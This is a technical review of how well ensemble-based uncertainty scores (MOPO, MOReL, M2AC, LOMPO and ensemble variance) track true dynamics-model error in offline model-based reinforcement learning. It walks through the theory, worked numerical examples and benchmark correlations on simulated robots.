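# How well ensemble uncertainty predicts true model error in offline reinforcement learning

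## How offline reinforcement learning uses an ensemble to judge its own model

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains the policy on a fixed dataset of past behaviour, without interacting with the environment during training. This suits fields such as healthcare, industrial automation and driving, where a badly chosen exploratory action can do harm. Model-based methods first fit a dynamics model, which predicts what will happen next, and then train the policy inside that model as though it were the real environment.

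A learned dynamics model is reliable only where the dataset gave it something to learn from. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, even where the score is high only because the model is wrong, a problem called model exploitation. The common defence is an ensemble, a set of dynamics models trained on the same task from different random starts or data samples. Where their predictions differ widely, the method treats the model as untrustworthy and steers the policy away. This defence assumes that the models disagree widely where their true error is large. An offline method cannot check that assumption against the environment during training, so a failure may first appear when the policy runs on a real machine.

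### A hopping robot and its learned model

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a standard test case. Its state s consists of the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the speeds of all of these. An action a is a set of torques at the joints. The reward r is mainly for moving forward without falling. The dataset consists of transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state s′. A dynamics model takes s and a and predicts s′, and usually r as well. To generate training data for the policy, the algorithm starts from a state in the dataset, uses the policy to choose an action and the model to predict the next state, and repeats this for h steps. The resulting model-generated sequence is called a rollout, and h is its horizon.

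Suppose the dataset contains no stride in which the robot kicks hard with its leg fully extended. The model still predicts an outcome for that kick, and it may predict that the robot shoots forward when in the simulator it would fall over. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) showed how such errors affect training by optimising policies in a learned model with no safeguard. On Hopper and two other simulated robots, real performance could degrade quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, while the model-based training continued. Before that point, the unprotected method had done about as well as several earlier offline algorithms that use no dynamics model. This suggests that a flawed model can be useful for a while, but that the danger grows as optimisation continues.

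In most ensembles of this kind, each member is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution rather than a single prediction. For every state and action, member i gives a mean μᵢ, which is its prediction of the next state and reward, and a variance σᵢ², which is its estimate of how widely outcomes spread around that mean. All members train on the same data, and in MOReL they differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they process the data. Training pulls the members towards similar predictions where the data contain many transitions, but each network extrapolates differently where there are none.

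The variance that each ensemble member predicts is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment itself, which more data would not remove. The spread between the members' means is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

### Six ways to turn an ensemble into one number

Training needs a single score u(s, a) for each state and action, and researchers have proposed several ways to compute it. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses the largest variance that any member predicts. Kidambi and colleagues used the largest distance between any two members' means. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced LOMPO, which compresses a robot's camera images into a short code and measures disagreement about the next code. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan,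 He and colleagues, 2020) introduced M2AC for the online setting, where data collection continues during training. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared the scores from these four methods and added the standard deviation and variance of the ensemble as a whole, which are common in statistics but which they found surprisingly little used in this field.

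| Measure | Formula at one state and action | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ‖, where Σᵢ is member i's predicted spread over all state variables and ‖·‖ is the root of the summed squares | MOPO |
| Largest pairwise difference | maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | MOReL |
| Ensemble variance | average over i of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²), minus μ̄², where μ̄ is the average of the means | Deep ensembles |
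| Ensemble standard deviation | square root of the ensemble variance | Deep ensembles |
| Log-likelihood variance | variance over i of log Pᵢ(s′), where s′ is a next state drawn from one member | LOMPO |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | KL(Pᵢ ‖ P₋ᵢ), where i is a member drawn at random and P₋ᵢ merges all the others | M2AC |

In the last two rows, Pᵢ is the probability distribution that member i predicts. The KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical.

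In an invented example, five ensemble members predict the height of Hopper's torso a moment later as 1.20, 1.22, 1.21, 1.19 and 1.28 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest pairwise difference is 1.28 − 1.19 = 0.09. The average is 1.22, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.0050, so the variance of the means is 0.0050 / 5 = 0.0010 and their standard deviation is about 0.032. The ensemble variance also includes the members' own variance of 0.02² = 0.0004, so it is 0.0014, and the ensemble standard deviation is about 0.037.

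MOPO's measure, by contrast, ignores the means. If the fifth member had predicted 1.58 metres, the pairwise difference would have risen to 0.39, but the largest predicted standard deviation would have stayed at 0.02, so MOPO's score does not strictly measure disagreement. Yu and colleagues chose it hoping it would cover both kinds of uncertainty, and they took the maximum over members to be cautious. They acknowledged that the estimator has no theoretical guarantee.

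The measures from LOMPO and M2AC also depend on a random draw, so they can vary even when the state, action and ensemble stay the same. With the five predictions above, the log-likelihood variance is about 2.8 if the sampled next height is 1.22 and about 11.8 if it is 1.28. The leave-one-out divergence, with the other four members merged by matching their mean and variance, is about 0.3 if the draw picks the second member and about 5.4 if it picks the fifth.

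None of the six formulas includes the true next state, so the scores are the same whether the simulator puts the torso at 1.23 metres or 1.40 metres. The average prediction is off by 0.01 metres in the first case and 0.18 metres in the second.

### Penalising the reward or ending the rollout

MOPO feeds the score into training as a penalty. One imagined rollout runs as follows.

1. Take a starting state from the dataset.
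2. Let the policy choose an action.
3. Pick one ensemble member at random and sample the next state and reward from it.
4. Compute u(s, a) from all the members and replace the reward r with r − λu(s, a).
5. Store the transition, and repeat from step 2 until the rollout has h steps.

The algorithm then updates the policy on a mixture of real and imagined transitions. The penalty weight λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 3.0 for an ordinary stride, with an uncertainty of 0.09, and 4.0 for the untested kick, with an uncertainty of 0.6. With λ = 5, the penalised rewards are 2.55 for the stride and 1.0 for the kick, so training favours the stride. With the same ensemble and λ = 1, they are 2.91 and 3.4, so training favours the kick.

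Yu and colleagues prove that a penalty of this form gives a cautious estimate of the true return if u never falls below the model's true error. Their theory would also determine λ, but the u they compute in practice is a heuristic, so they leave λ to the user. They note that λ should be larger where the heuristic underestimates the error and smaller where it overestimates it. An offline user has no direct way to tell which is true.

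MOReL uses a threshold instead. When the largest pairwise difference exceeds it, the method labels that state and action unknown and sends the rollout to an artificial state named HALT. The rollout cannot leave HALT, and every step there earns a reward of −κ, a large fixed penalty. With a threshold of 0.2, the stride in the example would proceed as normal and the kick would end the rollout, however much reward the model predicted for it. Below the threshold there is no penalty. Yu and colleagues see a potential advantage in the softer rule, since it lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states without termination. Both rules are still used, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents MOReL's as the canonical way to constrain a learned model.

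M2AC places a weaker requirement on the uncertainty score. It generates a batch of imagined transitions, ranks them by uncertainty and keeps only a chosen share with the lowest values. In its hard-stop mode, it also ends a rollout at the first transition it rejects. Pan and colleagues point out that the score only has to rise and fall with the true error, because the method uses only the ranking.

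### What "predicts error" can mean

The claim that ensemble disagreement predicts model error could mean that disagreement ranks errors correctly, predicts their size, or identifies the rare large ones. Success at one does not imply success at the others.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, equals 1 when ranking the cases by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by true error, and is near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Pearson's linear correlation, r, also depends on how close the points lie to a straight line. Take four cases with uncertainty scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and true errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 1.00. The orders match, so ρ = 1, but r is only 0.79 because the last error is far out of proportion to its score. Lu and colleagues regard ρ as the better guide to how well a measure tracks error, because outliers and the shape of the distribution do not distort it. They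 also report r, since a gap between the two coefficients indicates that the distributions of uncertainty and error differ in shape. This difference matters for a method that subtracts λu from the reward, because if the measure gives moderate and severe errors similar scores near the top of its range, the method will penalise them almost equally.

Both coefficients ignore scale, so dividing every uncertainty score by ten changes neither of them. They therefore cannot show whether an uncertainty of 0.04 metres corresponds to typical errors of 4 centimetres or of 40. Coverage tests this by measuring the share of true outcomes that fall within the predicted range. For a range of one standard deviation either side of the mean of a normal distribution, the correct share is 68%. In the worked example, that range runs from about 1.18 to 1.26 metres. If only 30% of the true heights over many such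 predictions fall within the predicted range, the model's uncertainty is too low, and if 95% do, it is too high. A penalty weight can correct a scale error that is uniform, but not one that is small near the data and large far from it, which would do the most damage.

A method that ends rollouts needs to detect the occasional step at which the model goes badly wrong. Lu and colleagues treat errors above a high percentile as the events to detect and grade each uncertainty measure with two statistics. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad step receives a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision summarises the share of flagged steps that are truly bad, across all possible thresholds. The two statistics can differ sharply when bad steps are rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 steps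 are bad, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones raises 585 flags, about 85% of which are false.

All of these tests require the true error, which an offline method cannot observe. Researchers measure it by loading an imagined state and action into the simulator, computing the real next state, and finding its distance from the prediction. Hopper's simulator, MuJoCo, is deterministic, so each pair of state and action leads to exactly one next state and, as Lu and colleagues argue, the squared distance is a fair measure of error. Because the environment has no noise, any variance the ensemble members predict on these tasks reflects the limits of the model and its data.

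### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of offline datasets released with the simulators needed to evaluate policies trained on them. Its locomotion tasks use Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the flat running figure HalfCheetah. In its Adroit tasks, a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball.

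| Dataset type | Tasks | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Locomotion | A policy with random initial weights |
| Medium | Locomotion | One policy, trained part of the way and then frozen |
| Medium-replay (or "mixed") | Locomotion | Everything recorded while training a policy up to the medium level |
| Medium-expert | Locomotion | Expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts |
| Expert | Locomotion and Adroit | A fully trained policy |
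| Human | Adroit | 25 demonstrations by a person for each task |
| Cloned | Adroit | Half demonstrations, half runs of a policy trained to imitate them |

The dataset types differ in variety as well as in skill. Hopper's medium dataset has a million transitions, all from a single policy. Its medium-replay dataset has only 200,920, but they were collected throughout a policy's training and include its early failures. The human demonstration datasets are small and narrow, with 11,310 transitions for the hammer task. When a new policy strays from the data, an ensemble trained on many kinds of failure faces a different problem from one trained on a single competent gait. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark does not examine in depth inherently random environments, such as financial markets and medicine.

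Results usually appear as normalised scores, 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score), so random actions score 0 and an expert policy scores 100. In Hopper, the expert's return is about 3,234. A policy that imitates the medium dataset returns about 924, which normalises to 29. Scores can exceed 100. Later versions of the datasets contain better behaviour than the first, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The D4RL datasets remain in use, and *Minari* (2026), which describes a public library of reinforcement learning data, lists about 31 of them.

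The methods have changed fairly little in the six years since MOPO and MOReL. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) train an ensemble on records of a bargaining game, use the largest difference between any two members' predicted rewards as a proxy for uncertainty, and subtract λ times that difference from the reward. They compare predicted rewards instead of predicted states because this worked better in their experiments. They explicitly assume, as is usual, that members tend to disagree where the data are uninformative and agree where the data are sufficient.

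Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) write in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* that existing model-based algorithms measure uncertainty by the standard deviation of ensemble predictions. Their own method gives more weight to the members that predict worse outcomes, so it also relies on differences within an ensemble. They cite Lu and colleagues for the premise that extrapolation error is "highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty". Lu and colleagues measured that correlation in two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah.

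## What the theory requires and what disagreement cannot show

The guarantees for MOPO and MOReL assume that the true model error is below a stated limit wherever the method relies on the model. In MOPO, that limit is the uncertainty score itself. A correlation between uncertainty and error is not enough to satisfy this assumption.

### How an error in the model becomes an error in the return

Let J(π) be the return of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its return in the learned model. Both are sums of rewards in which the reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Let V(s) be the policy's return in the real environment starting from state s. The proof assumes the reward function is known, so the model can be wrong only about the next state.

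Yu and colleagues compare the two returns through a run that spends its first j steps in the model and then switches to the real environment. Call its return Wⱼ. W₀ equals J(π), because the whole run is real, and Wⱼ approaches Ĵ(π) as j grows. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in a single transition, which is real in one and modelled in the other. Before discounting, that substitution changes the return by

G(s, a) = average V(s′) with s′ from the model − average V(s′) with s′ from the real environment.

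Adding up these changes over all steps gives

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ × the discounted sum of G(s, a) over the states and actions that π visits in the model.

Suppose the model predicts that Hopper's untested kick leaves the robot upright, in a state worth a further 200 in return, but in the simulator the robot falls and earns nothing more. G is then 200 at the kick, and the model overstates the policy's return by nearly 200, discounted according to when the kick occurs.

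Subtracting γ|G| from the reward at every step would therefore make the model's return a lower bound on the real return. But G depends on V, which an offline method cannot compute. Yu and colleagues replace |G| with a larger quantity, c × d(s, a). Here d is a distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, and c limits how much V can change per unit of that distance.

Yu and colleagues offer two main choices of distance. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. It requires only that rewards have a maximum size r_max, and it gives c = r_max/(1 − γ). Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When both the model and the environment are deterministic, it is the ordinary distance between their next states. Wasserstein distance requires V to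 change smoothly with the state, which they describe as generally impossible to verify in their setting, so they prefer total variation.

However, total variation is a poor measure of error for a deterministic simulator. By this measure, two point predictions of the torso's height are equally far apart whether they differ by a millimetre or half a metre, because each gives no probability to the other's outcome. The constant is also so large that, with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 at one step carries a penalty about equal to the largest possible reward.

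The last step brings in the uncertainty score. Suppose that u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) for every state and action, and set λ = γc. Then

J(π) ≥ the discounted sum of r − λu over the states and actions that π visits in the model.

The right-hand side is the penalised return, which MOPO maximises. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalised return, then for any other policy π

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π),

where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's path in the model. One λε(π) is the penalty on π, and the other allows for the model underrating π. If π is the policy that collected the data, ε(π) should be small, because the model trained on that policy's behaviour. The new policy should then do at least about as well as the old one.

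The argument fails without u ≥ d. For a single policy, the lower bound holds if the inequality holds on average over the states that policy visits, but training changes which states those are. A policy can raise its penalised return by moving towards states where the predicted reward is too high and u is too low. So even if u is at least as large as the error on average across the dataset, it may be smaller than the error on average over the states the trained policy visits.

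### What the algorithms compute instead

In practice, MOPO replaces the required bound with the largest variance that any ensemble member predicts. Yu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a member's variance can recover the environment's randomness if the model is correctly specified, and that ensembles have worked well in earlier research. Neither reason makes this variance an upper bound on the error. Yu and colleagues considered confidence intervals with strong guarantees beyond the scope of their work and tested the heuristic empirically, including by comparing it with a penalty computed from the true error.

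In reviews published with the paper, the NeurIPS conference reviewers accepted the mathematics but questioned its connection to the algorithm. One reviewer pointed out that the simulated robots are deterministic, so a variance meant to capture randomness should generally be zero, although a trained network would probably predict something else. The same reviewer suggested that either something other than the theory explains MOPO's advantage over the same method with no penalty, or the benchmarks are a poor test of offline learning. They also called the bound very loose, because it has to cover every possible value function. After reading the reply, three of the four reviewers still objected to the gap between theory and practice.

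MOReL's guarantee has a similar structure. In the idealised algorithm, Kidambi and colleagues label a state-action pair as known only if the algorithm can guarantee that the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is at most α. A policy's return in the model that halts at unknown pairs then exceeds its real return by at most 2γαR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward, plus a term for any error in the distribution of starting states. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the first term is 19,800α. Returns can differ by at most 200 in this case, so the guarantee is uninformative unless α is below about 0.01.

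MOReL's bound still holds when the detector labels an accurate prediction unknown. The policy loses some useful behaviour, but the theorem accounts for this loss: the sooner a good policy would reach an unknown state, the more return MOReL may lose. The bound no longer applies if the detector labels an inaccurate prediction known, because the theorem assumes that predictions labelled known are accurate.

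Kidambi and colleagues also show how the guarantee tightens with more data, but that result depends on the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. This probability is useful when the number of states is finite and an algorithm can count how often each state and action occurs to calculate a margin of error. Hopper's states vary continuously and almost never recur exactly, so the practical detector instead uses the pairwise-difference threshold, which the user tunes. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward. It defines the known set differently to make the set easier to construct.

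Kidambi and colleagues checked the theorem's conclusion. With data from partly trained policies, the return in the halting model stayed close to the real return throughout training and never substantially exceeded it. This is encouraging evidence for the policies in those runs, but it does not establish that every state below the threshold met the accuracy condition. Lu and colleagues describe the problem as common to the field, because the theory requires a distance from the true dynamics, which no method can compute without access to them, so each method substitutes a proxy.

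### Why a high correlation is not an upper bound

Correlation does not depend on scale, so u can correlate perfectly with the true error and still be too small at every state. A larger λ can correct a uniform shortfall. In general, however, λ must be large enough to cover the largest ratio of error to u anywhere the policy might go, and a correlation puts almost no limit on that ratio.

Suppose a researcher ranks 1,000 transitions by uncertainty and by true error, and the two orders match except that the transition with the lowest uncertainty has the largest error. Spearman's ρ is still 0.994. If the model also predicts a high reward for that transition, training will push the policy towards it, and a transition that made up 0.1% of the sample could become a regular part of the policy's behaviour. If its uncertainty score is 0.01 and its error is 1, the penalty weight λ has to rise a hundredfold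 to cover the error, and transitions whose scores were already accurate would then carry a hundred times the necessary penalty.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Let the ensemble members predict μ₁, μ₂ and so on, let μ̄ be the average of these predictions, and let y be the true value. Then

average of (μᵢ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the squared spread. This follows from writing each member's error as its difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the truth, then squaring and averaging. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. For a state with several variables, the identity holds for each variable and therefore for their sum.

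Take two invented ensembles of five members, with a true value of 2.0 in both cases.

| Predictions | Mean | Spread | Error of the mean | Members' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48, 1.49, 1.50, 1.51, 1.52 | 1.50 | 0.014 | 0.50 | 0.2500 + 0.0002 = 0.2502 |
| 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 + 0.08 = 0.08 |

The first ensemble's members nearly agree, but their error is about 35 times their spread, while the second ensemble's members disagree widely around a mean that is exactly right. The second ensemble's disagreement does reflect some real error, since MOPO draws each imagined next state from one member chosen at random, and a single member is typically off by 0.28. But a penalty based on spread would be 20 times larger for the second ensemble than for the first, although the typical error of the second's members is only a little over half as large.

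The identity also implies that the spread can never exceed the members' root-mean-square error. The spread is therefore a lower bound on how wrong the members typically are, but MOPO's proof requires an upper bound. MOReL's pairwise difference has the same limitation. If two members differ by 0.04, at least one must be wrong by 0.02 or more, but both could be wrong by any larger amount. With a threshold of 0.2, MOReL would accept the first ensemble and halt at the second.

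Five networks that share a limitation can all predict 1.5 when the true value is 2.0. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota et al., 2020) distinguishes two sources of error. Parameter uncertainty, a form of epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about which network weights are correct, given a limited dataset. Model inadequacy is the error that remains when no choice of weights can reproduce the true dynamics. More data does not remove this error and may only make the ensemble members agree more closely on the same wrong answer. Members can also agree on a wrong answer because the training procedure keeps reaching the same poor solution or because they share network layers.

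Abbas and colleagues first demonstrated the difference on a curve, y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), with 5,000 training points between −1 and 2. They fitted it with networks of three sizes and compared the variance that a network learns to predict with four measures of parameter uncertainty, including an ensemble's spread. With the largest network, the ensemble fitted the curve and its spread was large outside the training range, as intended. The two smaller networks could not fit the whole curve, and the ensemble's spread did not reliably reflect their errors within the training range, but the learned variance did.

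This result helps to answer the NeurIPS reviewer's objection. During training, a network that predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² minimises

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

For a given mean, the best σ² is the average squared error at that input. Even if the environment has no randomness, the network does best to predict a large variance wherever it cannot fit the data. If the members in the first row of the table had made that error of 0.5 on the training data, each could have learned a standard deviation of about 0.5 while their means still agreed. The reviewer is right that such a variance does not measure randomness in a deterministic simulator, but it can indicate model error that disagreement misses. However, the network learns the variance only from errors on the training data, so outside that data the variance is an extrapolation, as the mean is.

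Abbas and colleagues then tested the same idea in online reinforcement learning, using Acrobot, a simulated gymnast that swings from a bar. They used short model rollouts to improve the agent's estimates of future reward, with dynamics networks of 128, 64, 16 or 4 hidden units. Using the smaller models without restriction severely damaged learning. When they gave less weight to rollouts with high learned variance, the agent learned faster than it did without a model, even with the four-unit network. When they used ensemble variance instead, the agent did about as well early in training, but its performance consistently collapsed later. They attribute this to ensemble members converging on similar, incorrect weights.

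They also measured each score's correlation with the true squared error, using an ensemble of 20 four-unit networks and averaging over 30 runs. The ensemble's variance became less informative as training went on, while the learned variance became more informative. Throughout training, a combination of the two correlated better with the error than either did alone.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they use a four-unit network, which is far smaller than the models researchers train on D4RL, so they do not show how often it happens in those models. They still give a reason to prefer scores that combine both kinds of variance, such as the ensemble standard deviation, over a score that uses only one.

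### Disagreement that persists outside the data

A method that relies on disagreement between ensemble members also needs that disagreement to persist. If the members came to agree even where they had no data, the penalty would shrink exactly where it is needed. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this cannot happen under a certain condition.

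In this setting, a policy trains on datasets from several related tasks, such as Hopper with different levels of friction, and then has to handle a level outside that range. One network summarises each task as a short list of numbers, z. An ensemble predicts the next state and reward from the state s, the action a and z. To prepare the policy for unfamiliar tasks, the method pushes z beyond the values in the training data and generates rollouts with the new values, giving less weight to steps on which the ensemble disagrees.

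The theorem gives a lower bound on an ensemble's spread at one fixed input after a chosen point in training. Let S be the spread at that point, and let D be the root mean square, across members, of the total distance each member's weights travel during the rest of training. The theorem assumes that a network's prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance its weights move, and that S is greater than L × D. The spread then never falls below S − L × D. For example, if S is 0.30 and L × D is 0.20, the spread remains at least 0.10, because further training can reduce it by at most 0.20.

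The theorem's result depends mostly on the second assumption. L and D are the same for every input, so the condition separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones only by the spread they already have. The theorem shows that existing disagreement at the chosen point will persist, but it does not show that a lack of data will create disagreement. D also includes all future movement of the weights, so a user can calculate it exactly only after training ends. Jeong and colleagues describe the guarantee as conditional and qualitative, and they tested its conclusion directly on saved copies of their model.

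They compared 11 such copies from each of three training runs on Hopper with varied friction. Disagreement on the training tasks fell by a factor of seven to eight. On tasks outside the training range, it never dropped below 11.5 times the final level for the training tasks, and it finished at 27.8 times that level on average. On HalfCheetah tasks with varied target speeds, the final gap was about fourfold. In these experiments, disagreement did distinguish unfamiliar tasks from familiar ones.

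This is still a much weaker property than tracking error. The theorem sets a lower bound on disagreement, but it does not involve the true next state or limit the model's error. Two unfamiliar inputs could have the same persistent spread while the model is nearly right at one and badly wrong at the other. The predictions between 1.48 and 1.52 would satisfy the theorem's conclusion if they kept their spread of 0.014 for the rest of training, even though they would be wrong by 0.5. The fall in disagreement on the training tasks does not prove accuracy either, since the networks in Abbas and colleagues' experiments also came to agree while their errors remained.

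In addition to using disagreement, Jeong and colleagues train the critic, the network that estimates future return, only on real transitions. They do this because they prove that training it on imagined transitions can, in the worst case, bias it in proportion to the model's error. They also compare disagreement with how hard each task was for an agent trained without their safeguards. The rank correlation was 0.55 for a four-legged robot that had to run in different directions. This is evidence about how disagreement relates to the difficulty of a whole task, not to the model's error at a particular step.

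## Correlation with true error on simulated benchmarks

In a 2022 ICLR paper, Lu and colleagues were the first to measure how closely ensemble scores follow true model error in offline reinforcement learning. Until then, researchers had done little to compare the scores. Yu and colleagues, for example, had tried only the largest predicted variance, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes. Lu and colleagues computed all six scores from the same type of ensemble, normally with seven members, and compared each with the true error for Hopper and HalfCheetah.

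*COMBO* (2021), which introduces an offline method that needs no uncertainty estimate, includes an earlier and narrower test of MOPO's uncertainty score. It uses two tasks that differ from the behaviour in the data: HalfCheetah has to jump as high as possible, and a four-legged robot has to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The data for both come from policies trained only to run fast. A linear fit from the score to the true error predicted the error poorly on both tasks, and *COMBO* gives this as a likely reason for MOPO's lower returns there. Lu and colleagues, however, consider it unclear whether methods without uncertainty estimates do better because the estimates are inaccurate, because of implementation details, or because of a weakness in the penalty approach itself.

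### Two ways to produce unfamiliar data

Lu and colleagues used two designs. In the first, called Transfer, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and tested it on other datasets from the same robot. For example, they tested an ensemble trained on the medium Hopper data on transitions from the random policy. The test dataset contains the true next state, so the error is the mean squared difference between that state and the prediction. These transitions differ from the ensemble's training data, but they are all real, and the policies that produced them had no connection with the ensemble.

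The second design, True Model-Based, generates test data the way offline training does. Lu and colleagues trained a set of policies inside the learned model without a penalty, from four random starts and for 500 iterations. They kept the five policies whose real-environment return the model overestimated most. They then used these policies to generate rollouts in the model, recorded every score at every step, and replayed each imagined step in MuJoCo to obtain the true error.

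Replaying imagined states in the MuJoCo simulator takes some care because a learned model can produce states that no real robot could reach. The simulator handled almost any combination of state and action but had trouble with very large values, so Lu and colleagues limited the imagined states to the range −10 to 10. The simulator also needs a displacement value that neither the dataset nor the model contains, which they set to zero after finding that it did not affect the predicted motion.

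They also checked whether the exploiting policies all relied on the same flaw in the model, which would fill the test set with near-copies of one mistake. They projected 10,000 imagined state-action pairs and 10,000 real ones from Hopper's medium-replay dataset into two dimensions. Some imagined pairs overlapped with the real ones, others lay where real data were scarce, and overall the imagined pairs were about as varied as the dataset.

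True Model-Based is the harder test because training has already moved the policy towards states where the model is wrong in the policy's favour. Each imagined step also starts from the model's previous prediction, so one error can lead to another. It is also the more relevant test, because these are the errors that cause offline methods to fail. A high correlation on Transfer shows that the ensemble can identify hard cases among ordinary robot behaviour, which is not what a policy samples during training.

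The five policies were trained without a penalty, so the uncertainty score did not influence which states they visited. MOPO trains its policy with a penalty based on that score, so the correlation on the states its policy visits could be lower than the one Lu and colleagues measured.

The choice of squared error as the measure of true error also matters. Lu and colleagues justify it with the Wasserstein version of MOPO's bound. But the proof uses the effect of an error on future return, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether this effect is even linearly related to squared error. For example, a small error in Hopper's tilt can determine whether the robot falls, while a larger error in the speed of one joint may have little effect. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun et al., 2023) uses a measure closer to the return. It compares uncertainty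 scores with the true Bellman error, which is the error in the estimate of future reward.

The comparison would be harder to interpret in a random environment, because the environment's noise would add to both the distance between a prediction and a single observed outcome and the variance that each ensemble member learns to predict. The two could then correlate well even if the model had no error. Lu and colleagues suggest that researchers could apply their tools to random environments, but they report results only for deterministic ones.

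### How well the scores rank errors

The table gives the rank correlation ρ, then the linear correlation r, between each score and the true squared error. Lu and colleagues averaged these figures over all the datasets for each robot. They repeated the tests with 12 random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds is at most 0.03 for the first four scores.

| Score | HalfCheetah, Transfer | Hopper, Transfer | HalfCheetah, True Model-Based | Hopper, True Model-Based |
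|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
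| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

The ensemble standard deviation has or ties for the highest rank correlation in every column. Its correlations can be converted into the probability that, of two steps drawn at random, the one with the higher score also has the larger error. If the score and the error follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, this probability is about 81% for a ρ of 0.82 and about 72% for a ρ of 0.61, compared with 50% for guessing. The score clearly contains information about the error, but on HalfCheetah under the harder test it would order more than a quarter of such pairs wrongly.

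The fall in correlation from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah is the most worrying result in the table. The correlations for the other three leading scores fall by about the same amount, so the change of test matters far more than the choice of score, which never makes a difference of more than 0.08. Lu and colleagues conclude that the field needs better scores for the errors that arise in offline training. Hopper shows no such fall, and it is unclear why. The difference could be partly statistical, because a correlation depends on how varied the test cases are as well as on the quality of the score. Transitions are easier to rank when the test set mixes very easy and very hard ones than when most errors are of similar size.

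Under True Model-Based, the largest predicted variance ranks HalfCheetah's errors as well as the largest pairwise difference does, even though it ignores disagreement between ensemble members. This supports the argument that a network learns to predict a large variance where it fits the data poorly. The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the members' means and variances, does slightly better than either score. Abbas and colleagues had found the same advantage for a combined measure with much smaller networks.

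The last two scores perform poorly. Lu and colleagues attribute the log-likelihood variance's weakness to its use of likelihoods, which can change sharply when the predicted distributions change only slightly. Rafailov and colleagues designed it for a model that predicts compressed images, where the dynamics are better behaved. The leave-one-out divergence comes from the online setting, where there is far less data. Lu and colleagues found that it became largely unrelated to error with the larger offline datasets. The random draw in both scores also adds noise to any ranking. This is a particular problem for M2AC, which relies on the ranking alone.

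### Good ranking with a poor straight-line fit

All four leading scores have a lower r than ρ. On Hopper under Transfer, the largest predicted variance has a ρ of 0.71 but an r of only 0.41, so a straight line accounts for about 17% of the variation in squared error. This helps reconcile *COMBO*'s negative result with the more favourable rank correlations, because a score with a ρ of about 0.7 can look poor in a linear regression.

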